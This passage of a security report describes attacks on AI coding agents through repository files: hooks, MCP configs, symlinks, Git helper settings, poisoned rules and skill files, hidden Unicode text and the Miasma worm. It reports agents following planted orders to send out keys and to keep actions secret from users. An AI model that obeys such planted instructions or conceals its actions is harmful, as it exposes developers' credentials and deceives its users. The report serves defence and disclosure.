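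Most of the companies did not accept this as a vulnerability. OpenAI and Google replied that the user had explicitly approved the command. Cursor closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about symlinks. xAI and GitHub had not answered when Adversa AI published. Anthropic rejected the report as outside the scope of its programme, but version 2.1.129 of Claude Code included new warnings for such copies.

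Adversa AI says in its summary that this version showed the real destination, but its detailed comparison includes two cases where the prompt was less clear. For a copy into `.mcp.json`, the prompt warned of a sensitive file but showed the symlink's path instead of its destination. For a private SSH key outside the project, the main question contained no warning, and the folder's name appeared only in an option to always allow access. Anthropic had made the attack easier to notice but hadn't fully prevented it.

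SecurityWeek partly sides with the companies, writing that SymJack is not a bug in the agents because the user could refuse the copy, but it concedes that the user sees nothing to worry about. Some of the same companies treated a closely related flaw, GhostApproval, as their own responsibility. In that flaw, too, a developer approved a change to one path and the client wrote to another. According to Forkast, Amazon, Cursor and Google released patches, Google for its Antigravity editor. Anthropic disputed that GhostApproval was a vulnerability in Claude Code. Two other coding tools, Augment and Windsurf, still had no patch five months after the first disclosure in February 2026.

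### GitSpawn: settings that belong to another program

Unlike the earlier cases, in which the client eventually read a harmful setting, GitSpawn uses the settings of Git, the program that records a project's history. Git stores them in a hidden folder named `.git`. One of them, `core.fsmonitor`, can name a helper program that finds changed files more quickly. Coding agents often run Git to check a project's state when they start. If an attacker has named a malicious program as the helper, Git runs it.

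Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published the finding on 1 September 2026. It covered eight flaws in seven clients: Claude Code (two flaws), Codex, Cursor, Goose, Grok Build, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code.

Hyrax explains that an ordinary clone doesn't trigger GitSpawn, because the `.git` folder must already be among the files the developer receives. This can happen when a client sends a project as an archive or a contractor copies a folder from a shared drive. A developer who only clones from GitHub is therefore much less exposed to GitSpawn than to the earlier attacks, while a consultancy that receives customers' code as ZIP files has more reason to worry.

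grith, which sells a security product for coding agents, tested a protection that Git added in 2022 and found that the planted program still ran on Git 2.43.0. Clearing the helper setting for each call to Git stopped the program, and grith reports that Claude Code now does this.

Sources disagree about which flaws have been patched. Hyrax counts four of the eight as unpatched on publication and lists Codex as patched. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* lists five as still exploitable: those in Codex, Grok Build, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code, and the second flaw in Claude Code. If Hyrax's total of four is correct, it is more likely to be right about Codex. The two sources agree about Claude Code. Anthropic had fixed one flaw in version 2.1.196, but the other, in a feature named ultrareview, could still be exploited in 2.1.252 to run an attacker's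 command before the trust prompt appeared.

Qwen Code, Alibaba's fork of Gemini CLI, was also still vulnerable in version 0.22.3, although Alibaba had accepted the report.

Rosales had found another flaw in Cursor a few weeks earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, a cloned repository could run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before the agent asked the user whether to trust the repository, and outside the sandbox even when the user had turned the sandbox on. Cursor fixed the early execution within three days, then closed the report as "informative", meaning that it saw no security impact. It published no advisory, so a company that follows only advisories would not have heard of the flaw.

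The table compares the main cases. The last column gives the latest status that the sources report.

| Client and finding | File | Effect | Consent required | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, hooks | `.claude/settings.json` | Runs a command when a session starts | Trust prompt | Clearer warning in 1.0.87; hooks still run after consent |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json` | Starts a program | None | Fix in 1.0.111 |
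| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | `.claude/settings.json` | Sends the API key to another server | None | Fix in 2.0.65 |
| Claude Code, TrustFall | `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json` | Starts a program that the repository has approved | Trust prompt | Anthropic declined the report |
| Cursor, MCPoison | Project's MCP configuration | Runs a changed command | Approval of the earlier version | Fix in 1.3 |
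| Codex, CVE-2025-61260 | `.env` and `.codex/config.toml` | Starts a program | None | Fix in 0.23.0 |
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | VS Code's `settings.json` | Turns off approvals | None for the change | Fix in August 2025; one report of a bypass, also since fixed |
| Several clients, SymJack | Symlink to the client's settings | Starts a program after a restart | Trust prompt and a misleading approval | Partial fix in Claude Code; most other vendors declined or had not replied |
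| Seven clients, GitSpawn | `.git/config` | Starts a program when the client calls Git | None in Claude Code's open case | Four of eight flaws open in September 2026, by Hyrax's count |

### Does accepting the trust prompt mean accepting the risk?

Anthropic also declined Adversa AI's TrustFall report. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Anthropic's position is that a developer who chooses "Yes, I trust this folder" has consented to everything in the project, including its MCP servers. Anthropic therefore does not consider a program that starts after that choice a breach of the boundary. Google and OpenAI made a similar argument about the approved copy in SymJack.

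There are good reasons to ask developers only once whether they trust a project. A developer who trusts a project usually goes on to run its tests and install its packages. Both can execute the project author's code with the developer's full access to the machine, just as a hook can. An extra question about the hook gives little protection if the same author's code runs soon afterwards anyway. A single trust decision is also easier for a company to test than a long list of special cases, and people who see too many questions stop reading them.

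The argument doesn't apply to anything that ran before the developer answered. Anthropic accepts this distinction and issued advisories for several such flaws. In other cases, much depends on what the developer could have known when answering.

Claude Code's prompt has become less informative on this point. Before version 2.1, it warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code, and one of its three options was to trust the folder but leave the MCP servers off. In version 2.1.129, which Adversa AI tested, the prompt asked, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The text below said that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". That word suggests the project folder, but an MCP server can read anything the user's account can, including SSH keys and other projects. The prompt didn't list the servers or offer to leave them off.

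In August 2025, Anthropic treated an unclear trust prompt as a vulnerability and fixed it by changing the wording, which is strong evidence that the wording of these prompts matters. A later prompt left out part of what Anthropic had added.

A more informative prompt is practical. In Adversa AI's tests, Gemini CLI listed the MCP servers by name and Cursor's command-line client gave a general warning about them, while Copilot's prompt was as vague as Claude Code's. All four preselected "yes", so pressing Enter accepted the prompt. A list of names would be of limited help, because an attacker can give a server a harmless name such as "linter". The developer would need to see and understand the command that the server runs.

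Claude Code already showed a second warning, in red and with "No, exit" preselected, when a repository tried to turn on the mode that skips nearly all approvals. A setting that approved all of the project's MCP servers brought up no such warning. Adversa AI considers this backwards, since an MCP server starts without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the system, and that the red warning is an additional layer of protection. That explains the design, but a developer who sees a serious warning in one case can still reasonably take its absence in the other as a good sign.

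A careful developer could read the settings files before starting the client, but would have to know which files matter and recognise that `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, which sounds like a convenience, can start a stranger's program. Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend such a check. It would have exposed the simpler attacks but not SymJack, which used empty files, and few people would think to look inside `.git`. Adversa AI believes that developers click through trust prompts dozens of times a week without reading them, which is plausible, but Adversa AI gives no measurements.

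Someone about to build and run a project has to trust its author anyway, but another user may want the agent to explain an unfamiliar project to find out whether it is safe. That user has to answer the trust prompt before looking at the code. The vendors' argument is much weaker in this case, because reading code doesn't normally mean running it. Gemini CLI's safe mode, which ignores the settings of an untrusted folder, suits this user better than a choice between full trust and leaving.

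Many companies run coding agents on automated servers that test each pull request. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's official tool for doing this on GitHub never showed the trust prompt and automatically enabled the project's MCP servers. A stranger's pull request could therefore start a program on the company's server, with access to any passwords and keys stored there. The company chose to run the agent on outside contributions, but no one there had checked that pull request's files and decided to trust them.

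Even a well-informed approval can become outdated when a project changes. A developer might inspect a colleague's project, accept the prompt and then update the project daily for a year. Any of those updates could add a new hook or MCP server. The flaw that let one repository pose as another shows that Claude Code tied trust to a folder's path, which stays the same when the contents change. Treating the original approval as consent to every later version would include changes by people who hadn't yet joined the project when the developer gave it.

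Cursor's fix for MCPoison addresses this by asking for approval again after every change to the MCP configuration. Developers therefore have to answer even when a colleague has only tidied up the spacing, and each harmless prompt makes them more likely to approve the next one without reading it. A client could reduce interruptions by asking only when the command itself changes, and it could show the old and new versions side by side.

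## How can a plain-text instruction file steer an agent?

Even if a client required new approval whenever a hook or MCP server changed, it could still miss a new sentence in `AGENTS.md`, because instruction files are written for the model, not the client.

### How the files reach the model

Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md` at the start of every session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the client joins the `CLAUDE.md` files from the folder where the developer started it and every folder above. It adds files from subfolders when the model reads something there. A project can also split its guidance into rules files and limit each one to certain types of code. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, the client doesn't shorten or summarise `CLAUDE.md`, so a malicious sentence near the end of a long file still reaches the model.

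Codex does much the same with `AGENTS.md`. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it reads at most one file from each folder, from the project's top folder down to the current one, up to 32 KiB in total by default. If two files conflict, the one closer to the current folder takes precedence because it comes later in the prompt. Someone who can change only one subfolder can therefore override the team's general guidance for work done there.

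Claude Code doesn't read `AGENTS.md` unless the project's `CLAUDE.md` imports it or links to it. But Anthropic's `/init` command can bring in instructions from other tools when it drafts a first `CLAUDE.md`. It reads rules written for Cursor and Copilot and includes the parts that seem relevant, so a malicious Cursor rule could end up in Claude Code's instructions.

A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, such as editing presentations. OpenAI's *Customization* describes it as a `SKILL.md` file with optional scripts, reference documents and templates. Claude Code loads the full skill only when the developer asks for it or the model selects it as relevant. A malicious skill for PDF files might therefore do nothing for weeks, until somebody asks the agent to process a PDF.

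OpenAI's interface ranks messages by role, which Bolin lists from strongest to weakest as system, developer, user and assistant. A project's instructions are sent as user messages, so they rank below OpenAI's own rules but level with what the user types. Claude Code also sends `CLAUDE.md` as a user message, so in both clients a stranger's file can have the same rank as the user's own request.

A company can install its own `CLAUDE.md`, which individual users can't exclude, but it is still only guidance.

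### Why the model has no firm boundary

The model receives the rules, the request and the contents of files as one sequence of text. Training teaches it to give some parts more weight, but nothing in the format prevents it from following instructions in text it should treat as data. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, identifies this confusion between instructions and data as the weakness that prompt injection exploits.

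A developer can tell a model to treat web pages as information and never obey them. The same rule would make `AGENTS.md` pointless, because teams write that file for the model to follow. The model therefore has to judge each instruction by its content. An instruction to run a script before changing any code could be a sensible setup step or an attack, and the model may have no way to tell which.

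Removing instruction files wouldn't solve the problem either. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports an attack on Claude Code and Codex that spread its instructions across a library's source code. The attack worked while the agents were checking that library for security problems.

### A crude order and a plausible convention

An attacker adding one line to a project's `AGENTS.md` could tell the agent to collect every API key in the project and send them to an outside server. A less obvious attack would be to write that the project uses version 2.3 of a file-upload library because later versions break the tests. Version 2.3 has a published security hole, which the attacker plans to exploit once the product is running.

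A reviewer who reads the crude line will probably reject it, because no project needs to send its keys to a stranger. The quiet line looks like the guidance these files are supposed to contain, and its claim that later versions break the tests might even be true. To find the problem, the reviewer would have to look up the library's security history, which few people do for a line of documentation. The model has the same difficulty. It installs the old version, the tests pass, and a search for malicious code would find nothing in the file.

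Crude orders have worked too. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a rules file to order Cursor to send keys from the code, saying this was for debugging. Cursor announced what it was going to do, searched the code for keys and tried to send them.

### Hidden text in rules files

An attacker can also try to hide the line from the reviewer. Karliner (2025) demonstrated this in March for the security company Pillar Security, in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. Karliner used them to write instructions inside a rules file that otherwise seemed to contain harmless advice. A person saw only the advice, but the model could read the hidden instructions too.

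He then asked Cursor's agent to create a simple web page. The page loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. The hidden text had presented the script as a security requirement and told the model not to mention it, and the agent left it out of its reply to the developer. The same attack worked in GitHub Copilot. Karliner gives no success rate, so this shows that the attack was possible but not how often it works.

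A rules file also lasts longer than a single malicious prompt. Once a project accepts it, it reaches everyone on the team who uses the tool, and people who copy the project usually copy the file too. Karliner found that GitHub's pull request review page didn't show the hidden characters either.

Cursor replied that the risk was the user's responsibility and kept to that view after Pillar sent more details. GitHub first answered that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. But on 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its website now shows a warning on any file that contains hidden Unicode text. It advises people to open these files in an editor that displays the hidden characters, such as VS Code, and check whether they are necessary.

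The warning makes this trick much easier to catch during a review on GitHub's website. But it doesn't remove the characters, and a developer who downloads a project without viewing the file online won't see the warning. It also doesn't help against the inconspicuous line about version 2.3, which is written in visible text.

### Where the figure of 84 percent comes from

Reports on poisoned rules files often cite a success rate of about 84 percent. The figure comes from the same study by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, who are not the team that tested the 428 routers. They wrote 314 malicious instructions, based on 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and added them to five popular rules files for different kinds of project. A script opened each project in Cursor or Copilot and asked the agent to refactor the code (improve its structure) according to the rules.

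With Cursor in Auto mode, the success rate ranged from 66.9 to 84.1 percent across the five projects. In this mode Cursor chooses the model itself, so the famous figure doesn't belong to any named model. The researchers also tested two named models on one of the projects:

| Client and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
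| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the malicious instruction almost twice as often in Cursor as in Copilot, so the program around the model made a big difference. The paper's breakdown of failed attacks gives 73.9 percent for Gemini in Cursor instead of 76.8, without an explanation, but that discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between the two clients.

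All of these models date from the first half of 2025. The researchers had also switched off approval for commands, creating the conditions most favorable to the attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched part of the intended one. Two of them checked a sample by hand and found that the agent had carried out the whole attack in 89.6 percent of the successes.

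Many of the attacks were also mild. One was an instruction to list the computer's environment variables, which an agent might have good reason to do anyway. In Auto mode, instructions that only explored the machine succeeded 91.1 percent of the time, while those that sent data out succeeded 55.6 percent. A company would worry more about data being sent out, but that figure comes from only nine instructions, each tried in five projects.

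In a smaller test with 20 instructions, the attack worked 15 to 19 times whether the developer asked for a refactoring or a new README. The attacker's wording made a much larger difference. The original text, which called the command a "MANDATORY FIRST STEP" for debugging, worked 15 times. It worked 17 times without the debugging excuse, but never with the excuse alone. The attack on auto mode in mid-2025 evidently depended on the firm order.

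The researchers then tried to get around a ban on terminal commands by telling the agent to write the malicious command into the project's main program. The resulting file contained the command in 277 of 314 attempts. An agent that can't run a command itself can therefore put it in code that the developer later runs. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) describes how a developer who approves each command can still miss a malicious one when the agent has queued many edits.

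### Malicious code in a skill's examples

Models have since become better at refusing blunt orders, so in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested skills that contain no orders. They put malicious code in the documentation's examples and configuration templates. A coding agent tends to treat such examples as the correct way to do the job, so it may copy the code into its own work and run it.

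The researchers wrote 81 skills by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn them into a collection of 1,070. They gave each skill to eight combinations of client and model, with a request to process a file using that skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results, and two people checked a tenth of them. Because the test began with the skill already loaded, it doesn't show how often a developer would pick a malicious skill from a marketplace.

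| Client | Model | Wrote or ran the malicious code | Ran it | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
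| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The study's headline range, 11.6 to 33.5 percent, is in the third column and includes cases where the agent wrote the malicious code but didn't run it. The agent ran the code in 2.3 to 27.1 percent of cases. Code that the agent only writes can still do damage if the developer uses it later.

Codex has the lowest rate in the table, but 61 percent of its runs crashed or timed out, and the researchers counted those as failed attacks. Among the runs that finished, Codex wrote or ran the malicious code in about 30 percent, and MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, did so in about 76 percent. These corrected figures are rough, because the unfinished runs might have turned out differently from the rest, but the table still isn't evidence that Codex was the safest client.

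For comparison, the researchers tried plain orders to carry out an attack after finishing the task, and none of the 1,070 worked. But they ran this test only on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, where the hidden examples ran in 2.3 percent of cases, so the fair comparison is with 2.3 percent, not 33.5 percent. They also used only one simple style of order. Other explicit orders might work, since a change of wording in the earlier Cursor test took the result from 15 successes to none.

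The successful skills mostly resembled routine configuration. Of the 25 that Sonnet ran in Claude Code, 18 changed where software comes from or how a tool is set up. Sonnet and GLM-4.7 ran none of the skills that tried to open a remote terminal for the attacker.

The only skill that all three models ran in Claude Code was also one of the shortest, at nine lines. It configured pip, the program that installs Python packages, to look for packages at an additional address. All three models treated this as ordinary setup work. Every later installation on that machine could then fetch a package from the attacker, even long after the session had ended. Companies often run their own package servers, so a reviewer might well accept this setting too.

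The demonstration made the change look a little more innocent than a real attack could, because the address ended in `.internal`, a suffix reserved for private networks. An outsider can't register such an address, so a real attacker would need a public one, which might make a model or a reviewer more suspicious.

The researchers' table shows that Sonnet ran 25 of the skills in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands, which suggests that the client matters even when the model is well trained. The researchers conclude that it hardly does, because only five of the skills Sonnet had refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But most of the additional skills must have been ones whose malicious code Sonnet had already written in Claude Code without running it. Sonnet was fooled in both clients, and whether the malicious code ran depended largely on the client.

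A sandbox didn't necessarily help. In its most automatic mode, Codex created poisoned configuration files for two package installers without breaking the sandbox's rules, which allow an agent to write files in the project folder. OpenHands responded to the research by adding a sentence to its standing instructions that marks repository content as untrusted. The model then refused all three of the previously successful attacks that were retried, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

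### Setup steps that fetched outside code

An attacker doesn't need a skill or a rules file if the agent will follow a project's setup notes. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in June 2026 for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting security flaws in AI systems. They asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running.

1. The setup notes said to install the project's packages and then run an initialisation command.
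2. Claude Code installed the packages and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error naming the same initialisation command.
3. Claude Code ran the command to fix the error.
4. The command started a setup script, which fetched a short text from the internet's domain name system (DNS), where anyone who owns a domain can publish such texts.
5. The script ran the text as a command, which gave the attacker a terminal on the developer's machine.

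In two lines of output, the developer read that the platform was initialising and the environment was ready. The attacker could now read any passwords and keys the developer's account could access. They could also change the attack at any time by editing the DNS entry, with no new commit for anyone to review.

The repository's setup script openly fetched text from outside and ran it. Hall and Engelbrecht write that the repository contained no malicious code, and the final command was indeed not stored there. But a reviewer who opened the script would have had good reason to reject it, whatever the fetched text contained that day. Claude Code didn't examine the script before running it, or at least didn't object to it.

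The account describes a single demonstration and doesn't give the model version, the permission mode or the number of attempts. A person who followed the setup notes by hand would also have run the attacker's command. The agent made it easier to skip the reading, since the developer had asked for a working program and had no reason to open the script. Even someone who approved each step would have seen only an ordinary command that the project's error message recommended.

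### How much better training helps

Much of the apparent progress between the two main studies must come from their different clients, attacks and ways of counting. Claude 4 Sonnet followed 52 to 69 percent of the malicious rules in 2025, while Sonnet 4.6 ran 2.3 percent of the malicious skills in Claude Code in 2026. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both studies tested, also went from following 41 to 77 percent of the rules to running 4.2 percent of the skills, without any new training in between.

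Comparisons within the second study are more reliable, because every model faced the same skills. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 ran about a sixth as many of them as MiniMax-M2.5 did. In OpenHands, it ran fewer than half as many as GLM-4.7. So a better model can reduce the risk several times over, although GLM did just as well as Sonnet in Claude Code. These figures don't cover the newer models that AI companies have released since.

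A rate of 2.3 percent may still be too high for a file that a whole team uses. If each session has a chance *p* of running the attack, and the sessions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* sessions runs it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 2.3 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 50 percent after 30 sessions and 90 percent after 100. A team of ten could reach 100 sessions in a few days, and a single success may be enough to steal the keys.

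The sessions are not really independent, though. The 2.3 percent is an average over 1,070 skills, most of which failed. Qu and colleagues repeated each apparent success at least three times and counted it only if most of the repeats agreed, so the 25 skills that passed probably work fairly consistently. An attacker can buy access to the same client and model, test many versions in private and publish only one that works. That file's success rate in a team's sessions could be far above the average.

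## Have attackers used these files in real campaigns?

Criminals have now planted malicious settings and instruction files in real projects. Researchers wrote the examples described so far and tried them on their own machines. The best-documented criminal case is Miasma, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that reached GitHub repositories, including some of Microsoft's, in June 2026.

### Package attacks before Miasma

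At first, attackers used the coding agents they found on a victim's machine. In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a tool for building software projects. Their malware used the victims' own command-line clients for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q to look for passwords and keys, so they didn't need to plant a settings file. *Miasma Worm*, by the security company SafeDep, puts the damage at 2,180 compromised GitHub accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories.

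The Shai-Hulud worm began spreading through npm and GitHub in September 2025. It returned in November and leaked credentials from more than 25,000 repositories, according to Florescu (2026), a developer who was later a victim of Miasma.

A later variant, Mini Shai-Hulud, also changed the agents' configuration. Hive Security reports that the variant infected 323 npm packages connected with AntV, a family of charting libraries, on 19 May 2026. The malware added a hook to Claude Code and a task to VS Code so that it would run again later. Uninstalling the package left both in place.

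By then, TeamPCP, the group behind Mini Shai-Hulud, had published the worm's code. Security researchers also blame TeamPCP for the LiteLLM compromise. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* notes that any copycat could now run the worm, so Miasma's close resemblance to it is weak evidence that TeamPCP ran Miasma too.

### How Miasma got in and spread

Miasma appeared on 1 June in 32 official npm packages from the software company Red Hat. The security company Tenable estimates that people and automated systems downloaded these packages 80,000 to 117,000 times a week. Tenable also reports that Whiteintel, which monitors the dark web, detected a Red Hat employee's GitHub credential and session cookie, so a stolen login is a likely starting point for the attack.

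On 3 June, the worm spread through another 57 npm packages, which ran it during installation. The same day, the attackers used stolen credentials to push malicious files directly into GitHub repositories, where the files could infect anyone who opened the project. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, five of Florescu's repositories received the same commit within 49 seconds, which suggests that the attackers used a script.

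GitHub's logs later showed that the attacker had used a token belonging to GitHub's command-line program, which Florescu had authorised in January. Two-factor authentication didn't help because it protects the login, not existing tokens. Florescu had rebuilt both his laptops in May and replaced his tokens, but he hadn't revoked the program's overall authorisation, so the January token still worked. SafeDep thinks an infected package most likely stole that token in an earlier wave.

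Each commit to Florescu's projects touched six files. One of them, `.github/setup.js`, was the malware, and the other five were there to start it:

| File | What starts the malware | Does the model have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code runs a hook when a session begins | No |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI runs a hook when a session begins | No |
| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | Cursor's model reads that the program is a required setup step | Yes |
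| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code runs a task when the folder opens | No |
| `package.json` | A person or a server runs the project's tests | No |

SafeDep and Florescu both write that opening the project was enough to run the hook. That is true if the client already trusts the folder, but in a fresh copy, Claude Code's trust prompt or Gemini CLI's safe mode should stop the hook from running. The people most exposed were therefore those who already worked on the project and had just fetched the latest changes. They were also the most useful victims for a worm, since many had permission to change the project's code.

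Florescu decrypted the malware without running it and found that it was built to collect credentials for GitHub, npm, the three largest cloud services, Kubernetes and the password manager 1Password, among others. On servers that build and test software, it could also read secrets directly from memory. It uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories that the attackers had created. With a stolen GitHub token, it listed the repositories the token could reach and planted the same files there, so that it could steal another token from the next developer who opened one.

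SafeDep examined 808 of the worm's malicious commits and found that all but three carried the name and email address of a real maintainer, so a maintainer looking for an unfamiliar author would have missed those. Many also had a false date from years before. The worm wrote to side branches (parallel versions of a project) as well as the main one. On 8 June, the team behind `metersphere/helm-chart`, part of a software-testing platform, removed the files from its main branch, but three days later the malware was still on three other branches.

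### Who took down Microsoft's repositories?

The attackers reached Microsoft on 5 June, when someone used a contributor's compromised account to push a malicious commit to `Azure/durabletask`, a library for long-running tasks. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026), from the security company StepSecurity, is the fullest report of the attack. The contributor's account had also been involved in an attack on 19 May, when three malicious versions of the library's Python package appeared within 35 minutes.

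Kurmi offers three explanations for the account's second appearance. Its owner may never have replaced all the stolen credentials, or may have had new ones stolen after opening an infected repository in an AI coding tool. Or the attacker may have used somebody else's token and forged the contributor's name. The second would be a clear case of an agent's configuration infecting a developer, but Kurmi doesn't have the evidence to tell which explanation is right.

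*The Config File Your Agent Loads Automatically Is the Next Attack Surface* (Callahan, 2026) gives a much shorter version, in which the worm uses five files to target four AI coding agents and the worm itself takes 73 of Microsoft's repositories offline within 105 seconds.

The count of five files is right for `durabletask`, but one of them was the malware itself. The other four, which started it, were for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. VS Code is an editor whose task runs without any AI, so the attack covered three coding agents and one editor. Callahan also writes that the attack takes effect before the agent processes any prompt. That is true of the hooks and the task, but the Cursor rule works only if the model reads and follows it.

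GitHub, not the worm, disabled the 73 repositories. Visitors to each one saw a notice that GitHub's staff had blocked it for violating the terms of service, and Kurmi confirmed each block through GitHub's API. The timestamps run from 16:00:50 to 16:02:35 UTC, so the 105 seconds are how long GitHub's systems took to block the projects, not how long the worm took to spread.

Accounts differ on who decided to shut down Microsoft's repositories, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut them down itself. Microsoft then told The Hacker News (2026) that it had "temporarily removed some repositories as we investigated potential malicious content". Its staff had at first given customers other explanations, including an "internal management issue".

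Kurmi attributes the blocks to GitHub's automated abuse detection. They happened so quickly that a program must have carried them out, but a person could have given it the list of repositories. Kurmi also checked 16 similar Microsoft repositories and found all still online, which a prepared list would explain at least as well as automated detection. The best-supported account is that Microsoft decided on the removal and GitHub's systems carried it out.

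It is also unclear how many of the 73 disabled repositories were infected. The Hacker News describes all of them as compromised, but Microsoft doesn't in its statement, and HaystackID writes that the public record doesn't establish whether they contained this malware. SafeDep names two that did, `Azure/durabletask` and `Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning`. Microsoft may have removed others as a precaution.

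One of the 73 was `Azure/functions-action`, which companies use to deploy programs to Microsoft's cloud automatically. Deployments that relied on it stopped working as soon as GitHub blocked it, and more than 20 developers reported this on Microsoft's forum within hours.

GitHub suspended Florescu's account after the attack, so he couldn't clean up his own projects. On 6 June, the malware was still available from all five.

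### Hooks outside the project

Deleting an infected repository doesn't necessarily remove the worm. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes a part of Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma that searches the developer's home directory for personal Claude Code or Gemini CLI settings. If it finds any, it adds its own hook to those already there. The developer's existing hooks keep working, so nothing seems broken, but the malware starts with every session, even in a clean project.

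For tools that rely on instruction files, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, the worm writes text that asks the model to run the malware and not mention it to the user. Karliner had used the same request for secrecy in his demonstration with hidden characters. Tenable doesn't report how often a model complied.

According to Tenable, these infections began with a malicious npm package that ran code during installation. The agents' settings kept the malware running afterwards. Tenable also found that the malware disguised its control traffic as traffic to `api.anthropic.com`, which Claude Code normally contacts, so a company could easily have mistaken it for ordinary use of the tool.

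Somebody later published what appears to be Miasma's source code. Dataminr counted 15 AI coding tools that the code could target, far more than the attackers are known to have targeted in June. The list shows what Miasma's developers had prepared, but not that anyone attacked all 15 tools. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes changing coding agents' settings as just one of the toolkit's attack methods, which also include publishing infected packages and moving between a company's servers.

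Tenable's analysis dates from 21 July 2026, so it can't show whether such campaigns continued into the autumn.

### A fake coding test and a secretive skill

When Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra searched VirusTotal, they found two files that look like parts of real attacks, in addition to the two redirecting settings files.

The first was a `tasks.json` file in a folder named `coding-challenge`. When somebody opened the folder in an editor such as VS Code, the file could make the editor download code from a GitHub page and run it in memory. The downloaded code was disguised as NVIDIA software. Somebody first submitted the file to VirusTotal on 19 March 2026, and for several days none of the security programs there flagged it.

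An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security firm, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it already tracks but didn't name. The code resembles campaigns, often attributed to North Korea by researchers, in which attackers send IT professionals a technical test. The pretext is clever because a candidate expects to open and run a stranger's project and may be in a hurry to impress. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report only a resemblance, which doesn't prove that the file was part of a North Korean attack. The file doesn't need a coding agent, because the editor itself runs the task.

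The second find was a skill file that contained instructions for the agent to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside server. The instructions were labelled "maintenance" and included advice not to tell the user, because that might "cause confusion about the security process". When Google published its findings on 12 May, the file had gone nearly two months without being detected. Antivirus programs mostly look for known malicious code, and the file's instructions were written in ordinary English.

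Google had little other information about the skill and doesn't report that any agent followed it. Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, including a victim, a researcher or an attacker checking whether antivirus programs will catch it. The skill is good evidence that somebody wrote such an attack, but not that it reached a victim.

Callahan cites a Check Point report as another example of attackers poisoning `CLAUDE.md` files. In the case described, a model refused an operator's requests, so the operator put the instructions in the file to make later sessions accept them. The attacker seems to have been preparing their own agent rather than setting a trap for someone else.

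### How many victims, and what did the damage?

The most careful counts of Miasma's spread come from SafeDep, and they cover repositories rather than people. On 5 June, it published a list of 123 repositories that contained the worm's hooks. Six days later it checked them again:

| Status on 11 June | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Still infected | 86 |
| Clean | 21 |
| Disabled, deleted or private | 16 |

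SafeDep also ran a new search and found infected repositories that weren't on the first list. Together, the two checks found 123 repositories still infected in 56 accounts, coincidentally the same number of repositories as before. Of these, 86 came from the original list and 37 were new, which brings the known total to at least 160. The infected repositories included a Nigerian bank's website and the coursework of students at the University of Chile. Most of the cleaned projects belonged to Microsoft or to a few individual developers who had noticed the attack.

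The real total is probably higher, because GitHub's search covers only each project's default branch. But infected repositories were less dangerous if the malware was on a side branch. Git normally puts only the default branch's files in the folder when somebody clones a project, so a developer had to switch to the side branch before a client could read the malicious settings.

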